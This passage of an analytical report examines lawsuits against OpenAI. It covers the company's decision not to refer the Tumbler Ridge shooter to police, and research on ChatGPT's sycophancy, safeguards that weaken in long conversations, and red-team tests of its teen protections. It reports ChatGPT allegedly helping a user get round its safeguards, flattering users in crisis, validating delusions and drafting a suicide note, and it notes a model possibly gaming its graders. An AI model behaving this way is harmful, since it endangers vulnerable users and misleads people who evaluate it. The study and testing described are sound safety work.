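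Kwon's denial is specific about Lehane, but in the quoted statement he didn't deny that safety staff had recommended a referral or say who had turned them down. The Journal had already reported in February that employees urged calling the police and managers refused, so that part of the story doesn't depend on the plaintiffs. The claims about the global affairs team's role and the alleged motive still rest on the plaintiffs' account.

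| Claim | Source | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewed and banned the first account in June 2025 | OpenAI and the Wall Street Journal | Confirmed |
| About a dozen employees debated a referral, and some urged one | Wall Street Journal | Confirmed that it considered alerting the police |
| The case did not meet the referral threshold | OpenAI | Its own explanation |
| Van Rootselaar had a second account | OpenAI | Says it discovered this after the attack |
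| ChatGPT helped her get round its safeguards and gave tactical advice | Mother Jones, from undisclosed sources | No response by 26 September 2026 |
| The global affairs team overruled a recommendation to alert the police | September complaints | Denied |
| Executives put the company's image before safety | September complaints | Denied |

The plaintiffs' most sweeping claim is that the risk of deaths "never factored into the calculation". About a dozen people discussed whether to call the police, which is unlikely to have happened if nobody had considered that someone might die. The claim could still be true of whoever made the final decision. Internal messages from those days in June should show who that was and what reasons they gave.

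### How OpenAI changed its referral threshold

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said publicly in late summer 2025 that its reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. By February 2026 the company had adopted the more flexible criteria it described publicly in April. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts about the criteria "several months ago".

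OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk before it calls the police, but it has changed the evidence reviewers need to conclude that such a risk exists. They can now rely more on the overall pattern of a user's messages, even if the user never names a day or a weapon. This should help with people who hint at violence, but less with someone who clearly intends to attack in eight months, because the risk must still be imminent.

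O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account now. This is a significant concession, but it is hard to verify because anyone who knows that the user later killed eight others can't read her messages as the reviewers did in June. For a fairer test, OpenAI could remove identifying details from her conversations, mix them with similar ones and give them all to trained reviewers who don't know the case. If most of the reviewers referred her account to the police, the claim would be much more convincing.

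OpenAI has not said when the new criteria took effect, and it did not answer when Global News asked. "Several months" before late February probably means the autumn of 2025, before the attack. If OpenAI had then used the new criteria to reconsider the cases it had recently debated and decided not to report, by its own account it would have reported Van Rootselaar. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not agree to a review of past flagged cases until March 2026, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI Faces Pressure After Canadian Shooting* (2026).

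This criticism of OpenAI doesn't depend on hindsight, because when a company lowers its threshold for reporting people, the cases that narrowly missed the old one are the obvious ones to recheck. There can't have been many cases that a dozen employees had argued over, so rechecking them would have taken little time. The information would have been several months old, but the police could still have visited her.

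O'Leary promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve detection of banned users who return and periodically reassess the automated systems' thresholds. Altman agreed to involve Canadian experts on privacy, mental health and policing in the company's safety decisions. OpenAI made these promises under pressure. After a meeting on 24 February, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said he was disappointed that the company offered no substantial new safety measures.

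In April Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI hadn't alerted the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

### Referrals since the change

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is about 15 a week worldwide, or one over the quarter for every six million of ChatGPT's weekly users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure, so nobody outside it can tell whether the revised criteria increased the number. OpenAI also didn't say which countries the referrals went to or how many led to arrests.

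OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

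Those dates mean his detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter its figure covers. His case may still be an example of a successful referral, but it isn't one of the 200. He also denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged him, tried to calm him or supplied the ideas itself. A fuller record would help the police judge a threat and be fairer to the user.

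Governments also request user data from OpenAI, separately from the referrals the company makes itself. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, it received 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, along with 146 other requests for the content of conversations or files and 620 for information such as account details. The referral figures cover a different period, but OpenAI seems to volunteer information about possible violence far more often than governments make emergency requests for user data.

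OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and another every six months. Rijo notes that the company hasn't promised to include referral counts by country. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals that police judged credible after checking. If that share is very high, OpenAI is probably reporting too few people, while a very low share would suggest it is sending officers to many harmless users.

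Other companies also have to decide whether to call the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, reported a user's conversation to police. Brinsa writes that the company has published no threshold for making such reports.

### The case for and against reporting more users

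The main argument for a lower threshold for calling the police is that missing a real threat could do far more harm than a single mistaken report. A visit from the police can frighten and humiliate an innocent person, but it usually ends within hours. Officers can also talk to the family, which OpenAI can't do.

Opponents of reporting more users to the police can point out that mistaken reports would accumulate, and OpenAI has argued that involving the police too readily could also cause harm. A visit from armed officers could end in the death of someone who is psychotic or suicidal, and someone who has only written a violent story could end up with a police record.

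Which side is right depends largely on how many of the reported users would have carried out an attack. Suppose that each attack would kill eight people and that a police visit would prevent half of the attacks.

- **If one reported user in 100 would attack:** 100 reports would save four lives on average and include 99 people who were not going to hurt anyone. That is about 25 mistaken reports for every life saved.
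- **If one in 10,000 would attack:** saving four lives would take 10,000 reports, or about 2,500 mistaken ones for every life. If one visit in 2,500 led to a death, the policy would kill as many people as it saved.

Many people would accept the first trade and reject the second, so a lower threshold is easier to defend when people carefully review a case before reporting it. Most classifier flags are false alarms, but a case that alarms several experienced reviewers is much more likely to be a real threat. OpenAI could estimate how much more likely from the outcomes of its 200 referrals.

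The effect of police reports on what users tell ChatGPT is harder to estimate. Users who fear being reported may stop mentioning violent thoughts, and then ChatGPT couldn't try to calm them and OpenAI couldn't notice the danger. Someone planning an attack could switch to a service that doesn't report users, while people who are only angry or frightened might have nobody else to talk to.

OpenAI has said since August 2025 that it may call the police, so users already have some reason to be careful. Fifteen referrals a week among more than a billion users would be unlikely to frighten many more of them, and even several times that number might not. Far more could be frightened if news spread that police had injured or arrested a few people by mistake. Publishing clear criteria would help because users could see that dark fiction or a burst of anger would not normally lead to a report.

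OpenAI also has options between ignoring a user and calling the police. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the company announced several measures in October 2026, including automatically ending chats in which someone seems fixated on violence and temporarily pausing accounts after several such chats. These measures burden a harmless user far less than a police visit does. They might have limited the help that Van Rootselaar allegedly got from her second account, if the system had recognised violent questions she presented as hypothetical. But they would not have alerted her family or the police that she was dangerous.

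### The June decision without hindsight

In June 2025, the people deciding whether to call the police knew that a user had described gun violence over several days. If Mother Jones is right, they also knew that she had named a real mall. They evidently knew she was in Canada, since they discussed calling the Canadian police. They could not have known about her later chats, and nothing made public suggests that she had mentioned her school or a date.

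On those facts, the decision was defensible under OpenAI's rule at the time. The user seems to have given no sign that an attack was close, and many people who write violent scenes never hurt anyone. The managers were right that the danger wasn't imminent, since the attack came eight months later, but the employees who urged a call to the police evidently thought it might be credible.

The requirement that a danger be imminent is harder to defend. It makes sense for an emergency call, when officers have to decide whether to break down a door. It makes less sense for a report that would let the police make enquiries, because they can do more about someone who is months away from an attack than someone already on the way. For serious cases with no indication of when an attack might happen, OpenAI could have had a separate process for telling the police that it knew of no immediate threat and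 asking them to look into the person calmly.

The decision to ban her and do nothing else was also questionable given what the company knew at the time. Staff considered her conversations serious enough to close her account, but they could have foreseen that she might open another. The ban ended OpenAI's only means of monitoring her, and the company warned no one who could check on her. If managers thought referring her to the police went too far, they could at least have put her at the top of the list of banned users to watch for.

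Reporting her therefore looks like the better choice, even setting aside what she did later. It would have meant one enquiry about a teenager whose messages had already alarmed several trained people. The decision would be harder if OpenAI had hundreds of equally worrying cases that month, because a fair rule would have required it to report them all. OpenAI has not published how many such cases it had.

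It is uncertain whether a report to the police would have prevented the killings. Officers might have spoken to Van Rootselaar, believed she was writing fiction and left. They might instead have found guns within her reach and had legal grounds to remove them, or alerted people who could have got her help. To show that a report would probably have prevented the killings, the plaintiffs need evidence of what the police would have found at her home in June 2025 and how they usually respond to such reports.

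## Training records and theory on why ChatGPT agreed with users in crisis

Chat records show what ChatGPT wrote to users such as Adam Raine and Allan Brooks, but not why. To prove a design defect, a plaintiff has to connect those replies to something OpenAI did when it built or tested the product. OpenAI has published two unusually frank accounts of one training failure, and researchers have since worked out much of the mechanism behind it.

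### How approval turns into agreement

Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, so developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments:

1. People judge replies. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same message, or a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments and gives every reply a score.
3. The developers adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

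If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, that preference enters training at the first stage. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people rated replies that took their side about 9% higher in quality than replies that didn't.

The third stage can turn a mild preference into a strong tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out the mathematics. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. In the standard version, the difference between two replies' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. After training, the probability of each reply is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β measures how hard the developers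 push for high scores.

Suppose a user wrongly believes he has broken the world's encryption. Before this training, the chatbot agrees with him 20% of the time and corrects him the other 80%. Raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons. For simplicity, all agreeing replies get one score and all corrections get another.

- Difference in score: ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.405 in favour of agreement
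- Odds of agreement before training: 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25
- Odds of agreement after training: 0.25 × e^(0.405β) = 0.25 × 1.5^β

| Strength of training (β) | Agreeing replies if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | Agreeing replies if raters prefer correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Raters preferred the correction in four out of ten comparisons, yet strong training almost eliminates it. The last column shows that the same procedure can also remove sycophancy. Whether training on approval makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on which kind of reply scores higher.

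Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to test how often agreeing with a user's error scores higher than correcting it. In their factual questions, the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each question, they scored 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. This made agreement more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the rest.

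These percentages come from quiz questions and don't describe OpenAI's own reward models, but they suggest that sycophancy can arise without anyone intending it. That makes it harder to argue that OpenAI must have set out to flatter its users, as some complaints allege, though a design defect can be unintended.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when people rate replies to their own messages, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT users give this kind of rating when they click thumbs up.

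### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had tried to improve the model's default personality and had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is much more detailed.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

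A modest change in weights can have a large effect on how often a chatbot agrees with users. Suppose a correction scores one point higher than agreement on the main signal, but two points lower on the signal from clicks. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, corrections lead by 0.4 points overall. If its weight falls to 60%, agreement leads by 0.2 points. For the chatbot in the earlier example, with β at 5, agreeing replies would rise from 3% to 40%. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

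Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The company's safety tests included questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could block a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because the other results were good, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

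OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. One user told it about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully," according to Georgetown Law. On Sunday night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

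The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the November 2025 investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted. Staff called the April version of ChatGPT HH. Four employees said users who tried it were more likely to come back every day, and the return rate had become an important measure of success. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH prolonged conversations and praised users too much.

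The employees' account conflicts with OpenAI's on whether sycophancy had been flagged. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the release. If those messages still exist, their dates and wording would show how early and how specific the warning was.

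OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but a return rate doesn't show whether people find the chatbot useful or can't leave it alone. Brooks also came back every day. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for distress, so it could measure what it gained from a more agreeable model but not how that model harmed some users.

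The commercial pressure continued after the first lawsuits. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Such a target gives a company a reason to prefer the version that users like, even if it isn't an instruction to flatter them.

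The April update, HH, was available for only a few days and can't directly explain the best-known cases. Adam Raine died two weeks before its release, and Brooks's conversation about pi began after OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI then restored GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the Times counts GG among them. Plaintiffs therefore need training records for GG and earlier versions, but OpenAI has published much less about those than about HH.

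Kristie Carrier, a Canadian mother, sued in June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), her lawyers overlook this problem of timing. They illustrate the April update's effect with a reply that ChatGPT gave Alice on 21 April, three days before the release began, so an earlier version must have produced it.

### Testing before GPT-4o's release in May 2024

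Many plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI rushed the original GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law says the company compressed months of safety testing into one week to release the model before Google's Gemini. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines allege that Altman moved the deadline forward, which "made proper safety testing impossible". Carrier's lawyers say Altman personally overruled his safety team.

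The main public evidence is a July 2024 Washington Post report, reprinted in the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter said safety team members felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the tests began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

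A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week had been enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand, and the company planned to release an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners". The Post's report supports the allegation that the tests took a single week, but doesn't establish that they should have taken months or that Altman personally overruled anyone.

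The larger difficulty for the plaintiffs is that the protocol tested for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI could have spent six months on those tests without learning how GPT-4o would answer a lonely teenager. According to Times of AI, a technology news site, OpenAI has argued in the Raine case that the model also went through extensive mental health evaluations before launch. The results should be available in discovery. Their value would depend on whether the testers tried long conversations or only single questions.

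Alice Carrier's case suggests that later updates may have contributed more to the harmful replies than the rushed week of testing did. GPT-4o became her default model in May 2024, and her mother's lawyers write that ChatGPT continued to reply appropriately that year. In January 2025 it was still encouraging her to seek human contact. By June, when she wrote about killing herself, it told her she needed someone to sit in the darkness with her and added, "Let me be that person." If this account is right, the harmful replies came from later changes to the model, her growing chat history, or both. More testing in May 2024 would probably not have revealed either problem.

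OpenAI's admission that in April 2025 it had no release test for sycophancy is therefore stronger evidence for the plaintiffs. GPT-4o had been available for almost a year by then, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so such a test was possible. In another statement, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called these instances rare.

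### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. In it, the company acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

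OpenAI didn't explain why this happens. Repeated pressure from the user affects the model's answers, as does the model's tendency to continue its own earlier agreement. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) examined conversations in which users kept suggesting alternatives. It found that models became less likely to keep their first answer and worse at recognising when a user's suggestion was correct.

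Another problem is that people often reveal their distress a little at a time. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers to test this. They wrote nine scenarios around the same everyday conversation, in which a user asks for help with things like cooking and messages to friends. Each scenario contained five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The researchers either put all five signs in the 21st message or spread them across the conversation, then compared the model's reply with what the support workers considered appropriate.

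GPT-5.5 and three models from other developers met the support workers' standard in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in only 3% to 6% when they were spread out. Two Claude models did much better in both conditions. The conversations were equally long either way, so length alone can't explain the difference. The weaker models seem to have responded mainly to the latest message without connecting it to the signs in earlier ones.

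This differs somewhat from the weakness OpenAI described in August 2025. Adam Raine told ChatGPT about his suicide attempts explicitly, so the model didn't need to piece together hints. Peart and colleagues' result matters more for users whose messages each look harmless. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes a similar risk in mental health conversations, where dependence builds through long comforting exchanges without any single obvious violation.

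Developers can also miss these failures if they test only first replies. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a safe first reply does not reliably predict how a model behaves later. Tech Policy Press quotes the Raines' argument that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5 suggests the company tested that model almost entirely with isolated prompts. But OpenAI released GPT-5 four months after Adam died, so the report is only indirect evidence of how the company tested GPT-4o.

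By October 2025, OpenAI had reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. In 2026 OpenAI still called it a "difficult, long-term challenge" to recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. Both statements could be accurate if the tests behind the 95% figure contained more explicit signs of danger than Peart and colleagues' conversations did.

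The weakening appears to be avoidable. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language grew over repeated exchanges with a chatbot, and that adjusting the replies when a conversation became riskier could reduce it. Plaintiffs can use results like this to argue that a safer design was possible, but they also have to show that it was feasible when the user was talking to ChatGPT.

### A formal model of delusional spirals

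*DelusionEval* (2026), a project to test chatbots on real users' conversations, traces delusional spirals to chatbots that amplify early signs of vulnerability when they should stop or help the user reconnect with reality. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this idea mathematically to test whether someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence could still spiral.

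In one of their examples, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model they are safe, but she begins with each possibility at 50%. Every round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion. If she currently thinks there is a 70% chance of danger, she says "dangerous" with a probability of 70%.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence. Because vaccines are safe, each has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming.
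3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

She updates by Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives:

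- New odds of danger = old odds × (probability of the report if vaccines are dangerous ÷ its probability if they are safe)
- An alarming report multiplies her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5
- A reassuring report divides them by 1.5

The researchers call it a catastrophic spiral when she becomes at least 99% sure of the false belief. With these numbers, that happens when alarming reports outnumber reassuring ones by 12.

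An impartial chatbot gives alarming reports 40% of the time whatever she thinks, so her belief will nearly always approach the truth. With π at 0.6, the probability of an alarming report is 0.16 + 0.6 × her belief in danger. That is 22% if she puts the danger at 10%, 46% if she puts it at 50%, and 70% if she puts it at 90%. Alarming reports become more likely than reassuring ones once her belief passes about 57%, and a single alarming report at the start takes her past that point, from 50% to 60%. She can still recover by chance, but each further alarming report makes recovery less likely.

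Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy (π). Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common even at a π of 0.1, and occurred in half of conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic. They also tested a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer, which indicates that sycophancy itself contributed to the harm.

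They then tried two remedies. The first was a chatbot that never states anything false. It reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them, because it could still select which truths to report. At least one of the two pieces of evidence is alarming in 64% of rounds, so a sycophantic chatbot can usually give her a true reason to worry.

The second remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so she had to estimate how sycophantic it was while also trying to learn about vaccines. This also reduced spirals, but they remained more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery was obvious enough for her to discount it. With both remedies combined, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was 0.2 or higher. A warned user found it harder to detect selective truths than invented evidence.

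The model weakens the argument that only foolish or ill people could fall for ChatGPT's assurances. Warnings reduced the number of spirals in the model, which supports a failure-to-warn claim by a plaintiff who received none, but OpenAI could reply that a warning might not have saved that user.

Chandra and colleagues go too far in treating their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a chatbot's influence. That reasoner gets information only from the chatbot, while a real user can ask a doctor, listen to a brother or, like Brooks, try another chatbot. A less logical person who stopped reading the chatbot's replies would do better. Their model also covers only belief in a factual claim. It might fit Brooks's mathematical beliefs or Stein-Erik Soelberg's fear of poisoning, but it doesn't represent the despair of someone like Adam Raine.

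### An experiment on agreeable replies

*Science* published the final version of the study on sycophancy and social conflict in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side, on average, in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

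In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Compared with the other group, people who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

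Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the replies caused the difference. But the researchers deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts, and they asked people immediately afterwards what they would do, rather than tracking what they did. They could not ethically have given a sycophantic chatbot to suicidal people. They also compared it with a chatbot that didn't take the user's side, so the results don't show how people would have felt if they had talked to nobody.

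In a related experiment with imagined conflicts, whether a reply agreed with people affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, friendly style made no significant difference. This complicates the complaints about ChatGPT's human-like language, though warmth might still create attachment over months, which a single reply can't test. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults, cited by Peart and colleagues, participants given a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

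### What such evidence can support about one death

An average effect doesn't show how agreeable replies affected a particular person. A 10% fall in willingness to apologise could mean that everyone changed a little, or that a few people changed a lot and the rest not at all. An expert witness could use the experiment to explain that agreeable replies can make people surer of their own judgment. The plaintiff would still need the chats, the dates and evidence of how the user behaved before and after to show that this happened in a specific case.

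Rates of delusion would be more useful than average scores, because a jury could compare them with the more-likely-than-not standard. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 comparable users would develop a delusion with an impartial chatbot and 5 in 1,000 with a sycophantic one. If sycophancy prevented no delusions, it would account for three of the five cases, or 60%. If the rate with the sycophantic chatbot were 3 in 1,000 instead, sycophancy would account for only one case in three. Chandra and colleagues' simulations can't supply these rates, because their results depend on numbers chosen for an imaginary user.

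OpenAI could produce better evidence about a particular reply if it has kept its old models. Experts could take Adam Raine's conversation up to the message in which he said he wanted his family to find something and stop him. They could run it 100 times through the version he used, with the same instructions and saved memories, and 100 times through versions trained with less weight on user approval. If the original told him to hide it in 60 runs and an alternative did so in two, the training would very probably explain the reply.

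Even that test would start from weeks of messages that the original model had helped shape, so it might understate how differently a less sycophantic model would have responded to Adam from the beginning. It also couldn't show what he would have done after a better answer.

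## Controlled tests of ChatGPT's replies and of its protections for teenagers

Researchers, campaigners and OpenAI have sent ChatGPT thousands of prepared messages since 2025 and graded its replies. These tests can show how often ChatGPT fails under set conditions, which one plaintiff's chats can't. The results range from 100% refusals to 82% harmful replies, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was designed.

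### Single questions rated by clinicians

RAND, an American research organisation, published its test on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. Ryan McBain and colleagues asked 13 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists to rate how risky 30 questions about suicide would be to answer. The researchers sorted the questions into five levels of risk and put each one to ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 100 times, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions* (2025). They repeated the questions because a chatbot can answer the same question safely one time and dangerously the next.

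Two researchers then marked each of the 9,000 replies as direct if it gave specific information, or non-direct if it deflected, generalised or refused. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reported that ChatGPT never answered the riskiest questions directly and always answered the least risky ones, such as questions about suicide statistics. It directly answered questions at the second-highest risk level 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. In Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), one of the researchers said ChatGPT had answered one of these questions on all 100 attempts.

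The 78% figure is more relevant to the lawsuits than the perfect record on the riskiest questions. Those questions openly asked for instructions, while many of the questions one level down asked for a fact that a suicidal person could use. Whether ChatGPT answered seems to have depended on how openly a question revealed its purpose. Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey allegedly got dangerous answers in a similar way, by giving a harmless reason for asking.

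Even the perfect record doesn't rule out occasional dangerous answers. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to a question 3% of the time, about one in 20 runs of 100 attempts would still contain none. The researchers also asked their questions without weeks of earlier conversation. And because OpenAI had released GPT-5 that same month, they almost certainly tested an older model.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

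The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also published the results of a test in August 2025. Its researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers and classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT replies as dangerous. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* quoted the group's head, Imran Ahmed, as saying, "This AI keeps saying yes." OpenAI replied that conversations can begin harmlessly and move into more sensitive territory, and that its work was continuing.

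In November 2026 the group published another test, *Safety Not Found*, in which it rated 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children as harmful. The share rose to 82% when the researchers used simple techniques to get round the safeguards. ChatGPT also wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which slightly misnames the group. ChatGPT had offered to help Adam Raine write a similar letter 19 months earlier.

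The result depends heavily on which messages the researchers chose, so the fall from more than half to 41% doesn't establish that ChatGPT improved, and 41% isn't an estimate of how often real children get a harmful reply. The group also isn't neutral, since it says its earlier research is helping Oregon sue OpenAI. But a letter like that is a serious failure whatever the overall rate, and OpenAI can check it against its own records.

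### Simulated long conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company's figure of more than 95% reliability in long conversations comes from a test built from realistic scenarios that were likely to make the model fail. But its published chart covers conversations in which users ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. Such requests are easier to recognise than the scattered hints that Peart and colleagues used.

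OpenAI has since added a test closer to Peart and colleagues'. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI ran them with and without the safety summaries that carry warnings from earlier chats, and reported significant gains for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI introduced the summaries, they covered only self-harm and harm to others, so they might not have helped Allan Brooks, whose delusion was about mathematics.

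The same system card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, both include mental health tests in which simulated users try to provoke a bad reply. Unlike a fixed list of messages, a simulated user can change course after each reply, as a real one would. But software playing a suicidal teenager can't show whether a reply would have comforted a real one. DelusionEval starts from real users' conversations, which makes the early messages more realistic, but it is still uncertain what the person would have written next.

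### OpenAI's own scores

The October 2025 report contains OpenAI's most detailed published scores on these subjects. The company compared two versions of GPT-5, from 15 August and 3 October, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. An automatic grader checked whether the replies followed OpenAI's written rules. Separately, psychiatrists and psychologists compared the October version with GPT-4o.

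| Subject | Compliant, August version | Compliant, October version | Clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer undesired replies (630 reviewed) |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer (677 reviewed) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer (507 reviewed) |

Automatic grading showed a much larger improvement than the clinicians found. On psychosis and mania, the automatically graded failure rate fell from 73% to 8% in seven weeks, a cut of 89%, while the clinicians found a cut of 39% compared with the much older GPT-4o. The gap may be partly because the two groups of conversations differed in difficulty. OpenAI also used its written rules both to train the model and to grade it, so the model may have learned to satisfy those rules without improving as much by a psychiatrist's standards.

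The clinicians' judgments were also uncertain, as they agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies. Two clinicians who each approved 70% of replies at random would agree 58% of the time, so the observed agreement was only moderately better than chance. A difference of a few points between two models on such a test could easily disappear with different reviewers.

The clinicians' percentages are also relative. A 52% reduction could mean that undesired replies fell from 50% to 24%, or from 5% to 2.4%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. It estimated that in actual use, replies that broke its rules fell by 65% both for suicide and for psychosis and mania, and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

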